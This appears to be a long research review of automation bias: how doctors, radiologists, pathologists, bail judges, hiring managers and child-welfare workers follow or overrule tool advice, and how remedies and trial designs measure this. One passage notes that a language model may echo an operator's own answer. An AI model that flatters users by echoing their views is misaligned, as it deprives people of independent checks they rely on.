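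Physicians may be no more easily misled by an AI than by a colleague. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers' odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high after a wrong first reading by the AI as after one by a person. But the AI and the human first readers did not make the same set of mistakes, and the AI's may have been easier to spot.

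### Physicians trained to question the tool

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

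Half of the physicians could see the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor, according to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers for the quality of the reasoning and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

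The 14-point gap is between physicians given wrong advice and physicians given right advice. Because the trial had no group without advice, it cannot show how much of the gap is harm from the errors and how much is help from the right advice. Nearly all of it would be harm if the physicians would have scored 84% without advice, but almost none would be if they would have scored 74%. Some harm is likely, given the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, but that experiment used a different tool and different cases.

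In another respect, the 14-point difference probably understates the effect. Only three of the six recommendations were wrong, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. The advice was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, so the rest could not have been misled by it.

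Everyone in the trial had taken the 20-hour training course, and wrong advice still misled some physicians. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because no untrained group faced the same errors.

### What experience protects against

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experts resist wrong advice better than beginners. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build the system's credibility, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

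| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the tool's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group scored 26 percentage points higher than the least experienced, but still misread more than half of the mammograms. A hospital that observed its radiologists only when the tool was right could not tell which of them would read mammograms accurately when it was wrong.

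Like the trial in Pakistan, this experiment lacked an unaided baseline. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a later experiment that had one. Ten British readers judged 60 screening examinations unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. For the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, their median recall fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. For the 14 healthy examinations that it wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Readers dismissed many of its false alarms but seem to have been reassured by the absence of a mark.

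Both changes mean that readers recalled fewer women, and the round with the tool always came second. Some of the 32-point fall could therefore have come from a general shift between rounds in how readily they recalled women. But eye tracking showed that readers fixated on the missed cancers slightly less often with the tool (0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 unaided), which suggests that the missing marks also had some effect.

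Later studies mostly find that experience reduces deference, but they also show that experienced professionals can be wrong when they go against the advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before and after seeing a tool's answer. When that answer differed from their first diagnosis, professors accepted it in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. The professors' final diagnosis was wrong in 15 of the 26 cases where they rejected the tool's answer, while the answers that clinicians accepted were right 96% of the time. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a right answer that matched the tool's.

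Professionals can also appear more or less independent of the advice depending on what researchers score. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave radiology residents wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where residents still chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. A study that recorded only the category would have counted the residents as resisting the wrong advice in those cases.

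### When patients' outcomes contradict the tool

Doctors in the experiments above had to recognise an error from the case alone. Seeing outcomes should make this easier. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 223 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as barely sensitive. After deciding whether to treat each patient, the physicians immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

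The labels were meaningless, because the treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either in the second. At the end, physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
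| Recovered with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels when treating patients and still believed them afterwards. In the first experiment, their choices helped make the labels look right. The average physician treated 27 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others, and so would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. Physicians would have had to compare only the treated patients to see that the two groups responded equally.

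Even that comparison would have been noisy, because recovery rates in groups of 27 and 17 treated patients could easily differ by 20 percentage points or more by chance. A physician who began with good reason to trust the classification could therefore have kept some belief in it.

The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. On average, each physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients would seldom have differed by more than 24 points. Yet physicians rated a useless treatment at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other. The AI did not cause all of this error, since people often credit an ineffective treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the experiments had no group without labels. Only the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings can be attributed to the classification.

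It is also unclear whether the labels had to come from an AI. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using a classification that they did not explicitly attribute to AI. In the first of the new experiments, physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability did not predict how far they followed it, which is another reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

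Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels may have been sensible at the start. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and may have assumed that someone had validated the system. A doctor in an ordinary clinic would have more grounds for doubt, but would rarely see the outcome within seconds or have 60 near-identical patients to compare.

### A tool that is seldom wrong

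Nobody planted errors in the lung-pathology trial by Guo and colleagues. Of the 5,264 readings with the tool, it was wrong in 120 (2.3%). These ended as follows:

| Final diagnosis when the tool was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Right | 26 |
| Same as the tool's, and the pathologist was also wrong without it | 81 |
| Same as the tool's, but the pathologist was right without it | 12 |
| Wrong in some other way | 1 |

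By the traditional measure, the over-reliance rate was 78% (94 out of 120), close to the failure rate of Dratsch's least experienced radiologists. Yet the tool's errors turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in only 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total. In 477 readings, pathologists were wrong without the tool and right with it.

The pathologists lost only 12 right answers to wrong advice, mainly because the tool was seldom wrong and, when it was, they were usually wrong without it too. They were right without it in at most 39 of the 120 readings where it was wrong, so they lost at least 31% of those right answers. That is close to the 35% among the dermatology physicians who used CORA, so these pathologists do not seem to have been unusually good at resisting errors.

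Some of the 12 may reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same slide rather than the tool's influence. Another 20 diagnoses went from right to wrong but did not meet the trial's definition of harm from adopting an error.

The pathologists' accuracy with the tool was 91.7%, which means they made about 437 wrong diagnoses. Only 94 of those followed wrong advice. In the other 340 or so, the tool had displayed the right answer, so making these pathologists more sceptical of it could easily have done more harm than good.

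The tool might do worse elsewhere. The trial took place at a single hospital, whose slides had also helped to train it.

### Does planting errors in half the cases exaggerate the problem?

The harm that wrong advice does across a whole caseload depends on three things:

extra errors = cases × share in which the tool is wrong × share of those the operator would get right alone × share of those right answers the operator gives up

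For the lung-pathology trial, this gives 1,000 × 0.023 × 0.325 × 0.31, or about 2 extra errors per 1,000 readings. If the tool had been wrong in half the cases and nothing else had changed, the figure would be 50. If researchers had also planted the errors at random, on cases that the pathologists would get right 83% of the time, it would be about 130. The pathologists would then appear to be more than 50 times as badly affected, even though they were no more gullible than before.

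So the usual study design exaggerates the total harm by making errors more common than in real use and by putting many of them in cases that professionals can solve. Real tools often fail on cases that people also get wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* examined errors that a tool made without researchers planting them. Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, but so did 40.4% of physicians who had not seen it. The difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, most of those who matched the wrong suggestion would have given the same diagnosis without it.

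Studies that plant errors may still underestimate how likely operators are to miss any given error. Several bad recommendations in an hour give an operator reason to become suspicious, which one error a week would not. The screening radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, which suggests how large this effect might be, although they were looking for disease rather than bad advice. The total harm from a very accurate tool would still be small. If the pathologists had given up all 39 right answers at risk, the harm would have been about 7 errors per 1,000 readings.

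In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure brought participants' answers closer to the tool's wrong advice. The clearest form of automation bias, an error that would have been unlikely without the tool, occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few of them to show an effect.

Evidence from practice is sparse. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help and physicians who did not, and found no detectable difference. This is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison did not separate out cases where the chatbot was wrong.

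Some tools in use are also wrong far more often than the one in the lung-pathology trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an independent test of a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals had installed. The system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. An experiment with errors in half the cases is not far-fetched for operators of such a tool. The experiment also shows what could happen if a good tool suddenly got worse, for instance after a faulty update, and nobody told its users.

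### Warning colours and accuracy figures

After the first trial, the team in Pakistan tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. This time both groups of physicians received the flawed advice, but one group also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation.

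Three language models from different companies determined the light's color by rating their confidence in the recommendation. The registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, defines red as average confidence below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange as above that accuracy but below 100%, and green as 100%.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point gap between the groups in the first trial, although the two trials used different models and the interval is wide. The design cannot separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light seems more likely to have helped with individual cases, because the accuracy figure was the same for every recommendation.

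If the score covers all six cases, the 7.6 points already account for any good advice that physicians rejected because of the warnings. But rejecting advice does little harm when half of it is wrong. Suppose a warning light comes on for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. Then 80% of its warnings are justified if the tool errs in half the cases, but only about 9% are if it errs in 2.3% of them. At that lower error rate, operators would either reject much sound advice or learn to ignore the light.

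Checking the warnings also left less time for the cases, since both groups worked in sessions of about 75 minutes. The traffic light is itself advice and can be wrong. If the other models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light turns green, and an operator who relies on it may be worse off.

### Making people answer first

Another approach is the *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. The operator may have to answer before seeing the advice, or explain why the advice could be wrong. The order seems to matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes research in which people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

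Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that it has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in one-off decisions, but also cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which three forcing methods all failed. The methods helped least with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the designs that reduce over-reliance most also tend to be the ones users find frustrating and cumbersome.

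The experiment with veterinary radiologists gives an estimate of how often answering first leads people to reject good advice. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who answered first were right 4 points more often when the AI was wrong and 2 points less often when it was right. If those differences hold, answering first raises overall accuracy only when the tool is wrong in more than a third of cases. With a tool that is wrong less often, answering first would be justified only if the errors it prevents are serious enough to outweigh the lost accuracy.

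Answering first can also use up the time that a tool saves. In the lung-pathology trial, the median reading took 76 seconds with the tool and 95 seconds without it. A pathologist who had to reach a diagnosis before seeing the tool's answer would presumably need the full 95 seconds, plus time to compare the two. If the operator's answer also goes to a language model, the model may echo it, as in *From Tool to Teammate*.

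Explanations might work better if they made the advice quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task. A marked region on a scan may meet that condition, but a page of fluent diagnostic reasoning often will not. A citation that only looks supportive can increase over-reliance.

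### Hiding doubtful advice

A tool could also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, which engineers call *selective prediction*. Jabbour and colleagues tested this under very favourable conditions. They knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. Clinicians instead saw a message that the model deferred to them. The clinicians' accuracy on these decisions was 55%, higher than the 50% accuracy of clinicians who saw the wrong predictions, but lower than the 62% clinicians achieved before the tool was introduced.

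The remaining loss came from patients whom clinicians failed to treat. Before starting, participants had to confirm that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against the condition and that they should make their own assessment. Many still seem to have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, much as the mammography readers did with unmarked scans. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, withholding treatment may do more harm than giving it unnecessarily. The increase in missed treatment was largest among clinicians who had not used AI in their own practice.

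## What happens when operators overrule the tool

Most workplaces show operators every recommendation, including doubtful ones, and let them overrule those they disagree with. The *override rate* is the share of cases in which the final decision differs from the advice. *Override quality* is how much better or worse the results in those cases are than they would have been if the operator had followed the tool. In a yes-or-no decision, an override is right whenever the advice was wrong, so overruling raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

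The override rate alone says nothing about competence. Suppose three offices each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and overrule their tool in 3% of them:

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 6 | 48 |
| C | 300 | 30 | 24 | 282 |

The three offices overrule the tool equally rarely. Office A's low rate is good, because its tool is seldom wrong and its operators catch most of the errors. Office C's is bad, because its operators accept 276 wrong recommendations. Office B would do better if its operators never overruled the tool. Offices A and C also have the same share of correct overrides (80%), so a manager needs to know how often the tool is wrong as well.

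The quality of overrides is hard to measure outside an experiment because nobody sees what would have happened if the operator had followed the tool's advice. Researchers have found several partial solutions.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended jail for the 16% with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges released 54% of those people anyway. Of the people the tool recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail. Overall, judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases.

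A judge may overrule the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which reflects her preference rather than her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the 83 with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. They then compared the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again under the judge's decisions and under the tool's. These shares would be the same for a judge who differed from the tool only in leniency.

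Some of those 83 people were in jail, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved if released. Much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done, they used the records of more lenient judges. The court's shift system assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

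These results depend heavily on estimates of how jailed people would have behaved if released. If researchers allowed for anything from the best to the worst possible behaviour, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of the method, which extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge, still gives a share of at least 87%, so the comparison with the tool seems fairly secure.

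The comparison with random release is less certain. Of the people judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, and the researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. A rough calculation then implies that only about 9% of the jailed people would have done either, so judges were jailing the safer defendants. But if the figure for everyone were 16.7%, which is within the margin of error, the rate among jailed people would be about 20%, and judges would have been jailing the riskier defendants.

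### What marks the better judges

The better judges overruled the tool about as often as the others, and at similar risk scores. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with only 62 judges this is weak evidence about police officers in general.

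Judges also saw facts that the tool did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and a pretrial officer's concerns. To find out whether these helped, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts the tool had. Both models did slightly worse than the tool. The better judges did better than the model that imitated them, which suggests that they used the extra facts well. The other judges did worse than their model, so the extra facts seem to have made their decisions worse.

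Compared with the better judges, the others were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither is a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge does predict misconduct. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

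The other judges also demanded money for release about 10 percentage points more often. Defendants who could not pay stayed in jail, and the study counts that as the judge's decision to detain. Some of these judges' apparent prediction errors may therefore have come from letting a defendant's ability to pay determine release. The better judges more often set conditions such as treatment for drug or alcohol problems.

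In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone did worse than the commissioners. This may be partly because the tool had a strict cut-off for recommending cash bail, which leads to many unnecessary demands for cash even if the scores rank people well. Angelova and colleagues removed this disadvantage by having their tool release people at the same rate as each judge.

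### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Recruits stayed about 15% longer once a firm used the test. Managers could still hire a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one. Among managers with similar groups of applicants, those who seemed to make more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner.

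A higher override rate did predict worse results here, unlike among the bail judges, but Hoffman and colleagues could know this only because they had measured how long recruits stayed. They compared managers' average results, so some individual exceptions may still have been right. If a manager is right about three exceptions out of ten, a ban would prevent those three along with the seven mistakes. That would be worthwhile for an employer who cannot tell them apart in advance, provided the benefit of a good exception is not much larger than the harm of a bad one.

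Managers may not have chosen to make some of the exceptions. If the best-scoring applicant takes another job, the hiring record can look the same as if the manager had rejected them. Workplaces that struggle to attract good applicants may also struggle to keep staff, which would link exceptions to short stays even if managers judged well.

### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what workers do when a tool in everyday use is wrong. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If a child's score for risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool flagged the call, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

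For some time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the facts used to calculate the score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers had seen.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All flagged calls | 66% |
| Calls flagged by mistake | 57% |
| Score shown as 11–15 but should have been higher | Almost 60% |
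| Other calls with a score shown as 11–15 | About 30% |

Workers followed wrong flags 9 percentage points less often than flags in general, but a later reanalysis of the county's data found only 41 calls flagged by mistake, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on scores that were too low is stronger. Workers investigated these calls about twice as often as other calls showing similar scores. More than half of these investigations led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% for the other calls, so the extra attention seems to have been justified.

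Workers had two sources of information that the tool lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the family's records, which still showed the correct values for the facts that the tool had read as zero. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people who start work with the tool already in place may not be as good at reading the raw records.

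None of this proves that workers noticed the scores were wrong. In the reanalysis, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that characteristics of the case partly predicted where the fault occurred. The calls with scores that were too low may have sounded more serious. If so, workers who judged each call on what they heard would have investigated more of them without doubting the score.

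The reanalysis also compared calls flagged by mistake with similar unflagged calls. Workers seemed to investigate the flagged ones more often, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This hints at automation bias, although there were again too few calls to be sure. The two comparisons are compatible. A mistaken flag may lead workers to investigate some calls they would otherwise have dismissed, but less often than a correct flag does.

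### Better results without following the score

The most informative recent field study is a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children reported to child protection. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years.

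Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families, but they seem to have been better at choosing which families to investigate, since investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the group without scores.

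Yet the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. The chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score in either group. An agency that treated a high score as advice to investigate and measured how often workers complied would have concluded that they were ignoring the tool.

Workers had good reasons not to follow the score. It summarised the family's history but left out the new allegation. State law required workers to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and a complaint about a family with a long history might not amount to abuse. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little. Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' notes that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history and let them concentrate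 on what had changed. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect, because the trial randomised only access to the score.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the tool would have alone, but that comparison depends on statistical assumptions, as it does in the study of bail judges.

Workers may also give some scores more weight than others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. An override rate averaged over all scores would hide this pattern.

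### Aims the score leaves out

The omitted payoff problem also applies to overrides, because an override that looks like a mistake may serve an aim that isn't included in the score. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Van Donselaar and colleagues, which found that shop managers who changed a computer's stock orders were taking account of the cost of handling goods in the shop, a factor missing from the computer's calculations. Those changes would look like errors if they were scored against the computer's own target.

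This objection applies only weakly to the study of bail judges, because the law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges might care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. When they weighted each kind by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. The more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the less accurate judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

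Hoffman and colleagues considered whether managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work harder. They looked at output per hour, which some of the firms recorded, and concluded that this trade-off was unlikely to explain their results. A manager might still value something that neither length of stay nor output per hour captures, such as how well a recruit gets on with colleagues.

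The objection is stronger for sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of a tool in Virginia that identified people who could safely avoid prison. Judges' decisions to be more lenient than the tool advised were associated with a defendant's age, marital status and employment, and could reflect mercy or concern for a family. Judges also gave Black people longer sentences than the tool advised, which is hard to explain by any legitimate aim.

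Whether operators improve on a tool's recommendations can depend heavily on the aim. If Allegheny County had investigated the calls with the highest scores, and no more calls than it actually did, it would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others. Workers who saw the scores investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 15. This counts in the workers' favour if the aim is to narrow the gap between the groups. To judge whether they also better protected the children in most danger, we would first need to know which of the children they investigated, but the scores alone would not have selected, were at risk.

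### Overruled cases are not typical cases

Comparing results in overruled cases with results in all the others can also mislead. In the bail data, people whom judges released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested than people whom both judge and tool wanted to release. This does not show that the overrides were mistakes, because the tool had already identified the first group as riskier. That group could have done worse than the second even if judges had released only the safest of the people the tool advised against releasing.

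The decision itself can also change the outcome. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers who could overrule a risk score when setting how closely to supervise someone. It used the random assignment of officers to estimate the effect of overrides, and found that moving people to stricter supervision consistently reduced reoffending. But stricter supervision might have helped anyone near the cut-off. To show that officers had chosen well, researchers would need to compare the people the officers picked with others chosen at random for the same extra supervision.

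### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Operators may also overrule a tool because they have lost faith in it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the alternative. In the best-known experiments, by Dietvorst and colleagues, people used application data to predict how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or a statistical model's. The model predicted better than people did, but those who had seen its predictions, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. In later experiments by the same group, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its answers slightly.

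Other experiments have found the opposite, which Logg, Minson and Moore named *algorithm appreciation* in 2019. Their participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than members of the public did, which reduced their accuracy.

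De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where someone could find the right answer. Algorithm aversion appears mainly in forecasting, where even the best model will often be wrong. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Logg's participants also favoured algorithms in some forecasting tasks. Two other differences between the experiments probably matter more. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model fail, while Logg's usually had not. The experiments also differed in whether the alternative to the algorithm was a stranger's judgement or the participant's own, and people seem to favour the algorithm more when the alternative is a stranger's.

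Operators' attitudes may change as they gain experience with a tool. In Virginia, the tool's recommendations had less effect on judges' sentences over time. That fits algorithm aversion, but the judges might equally have learned when the tool was unhelpful, or returned to old habits.

Operators can also get a one-sided view of a tool's mistakes. If a bail judge follows advice to release someone who then commits a crime, the mistake may become public, but nobody finds out when the judge follows advice to jail someone who would have behaved well. A judge who learns only from visible mistakes would come to see the tool as too lenient and would overrule its release recommendations more often than its record justifies.

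Fear of blame could have a similar effect. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. The results are consistent with judges expecting less blame if someone they release on a tool's recommendation reoffends. An office could therefore change its override rate by changing who is held responsible for mistakes, even if its operators became no better at spotting bad advice.

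## Whether skill grows or fades with use

Operators' skill and their reliance on a tool may both change as they use it, and a trial that reports only an average can miss this. Suppose a tool raises doctors' accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points over six months. The gain may have been 8 points throughout, or it may have started at 16 and fallen to zero as doctors stopped checking the advice. A hospital deciding whether to keep the tool needs to know which happened. The average also doesn't show how well the doctors would now do without the tool.

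### Four effects

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate these possibilities. Each effect compares results at the same point in time for people with different histories. In the formulas below, Y(past, now) is a group's average result, where "past" is whether they had the tool until now and "now" is whether they have it for the present case. For example, Y(on, off) is the average result for people who have just lost a tool they had always used.

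| Effect | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Y(on, on) − Y(off, off) | Always having the tool, compared with never having it |
| Immediate | Y(off, on) − Y(off, off) | Using the tool for the first time |
| Habituation | Y(on, on) − Y(off, on) | What earlier use changes for people who have the tool now |
| Skilling | Y(on, off) − Y(off, off) | Working without the tool after using it, compared with never having had it |

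The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. In an invented example, four groups of doctors diagnose similar patients after six months:

| Had the tool until now | Has the tool for this case | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 82% |
| Yes | Yes | 78% |
| Yes | No | 64% |

The global effect is 78 − 70 = +8 points, so the tool helps. The immediate effect is +12 and the habituation effect is −4, so the tool helps regular users less than new ones. The skilling effect is 64 − 70 = −6, so regular users do worse without the tool than colleagues who never had it. If the hospital tested the tool by switching it off for its regular users, it would see accuracy fall from 78% to 64% and credit the tool with 14 points, although six of those points come from the doctors' lower unaided skill.

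A negative skilling effect can reflect either *deskilling*, the loss of a skill someone already had, or slower learning. Suppose doctors who have used a tool score 64% without it, while colleagues who worked without the tool score 70%. If both groups started at 70%, the tool's users lost 6 points of unaided accuracy. If both started at 60%, the users gained 4 points while their colleagues gained 10. Only a test at the start can distinguish the two cases.

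Whether a tool helps or harms at first, and how that changes with practice, can suggest what to fix. If it does harm at first but helps with practice, operators should practise before they use it on real cases. If it helps at first but less later, they may have started accepting all of its advice or ignoring all of it. The figures alone don't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the operators.

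Comparing people at the same point in time also separates the effects of using the tool from other changes. Suppose the tool in the example added 15 points in the first week and now adds 8 for the same users. If new users now gain 12 points, habituation accounts for 4 points of the 7-point fall. The other 3 must have another cause, such as easier patients or doctors' growing experience.

### Staggering who gains and loses the tool

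Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial to estimate all four effects. Some operators always have the tool and some never do. Others start without it and gain it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. A trial with five periods needs at least ten operators, one for each possible schedule.

In the third period, for example, researchers measure the immediate effect by comparing people who have just gained the tool with people who have not yet had it. They measure the skilling effect by comparing people who have just lost the tool with the same unexposed group. Both comparisons work if operators do not influence one another and the tool does not change. Wang and Baiocchi exclude most language models from their framework, partly because these models can adapt to the user.

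Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether the operator sees the advice, as in Dane County. Every operator then sees some advice, so researchers cannot observe operators who always or never had the tool. Suppose operators agree with a tool more readily the more they use it, whether or not it is right. Suppose also that constant use would eventually raise agreement by 20 percentage points, but a trial that shows advice in half the cases would raise it by only 10. If the tool is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, each extra point of agreement adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points of accuracy, so the trial would understate the long-run benefit by 6 points. Imai and colleagues tested for such carry-over between cases in the Dane County data and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

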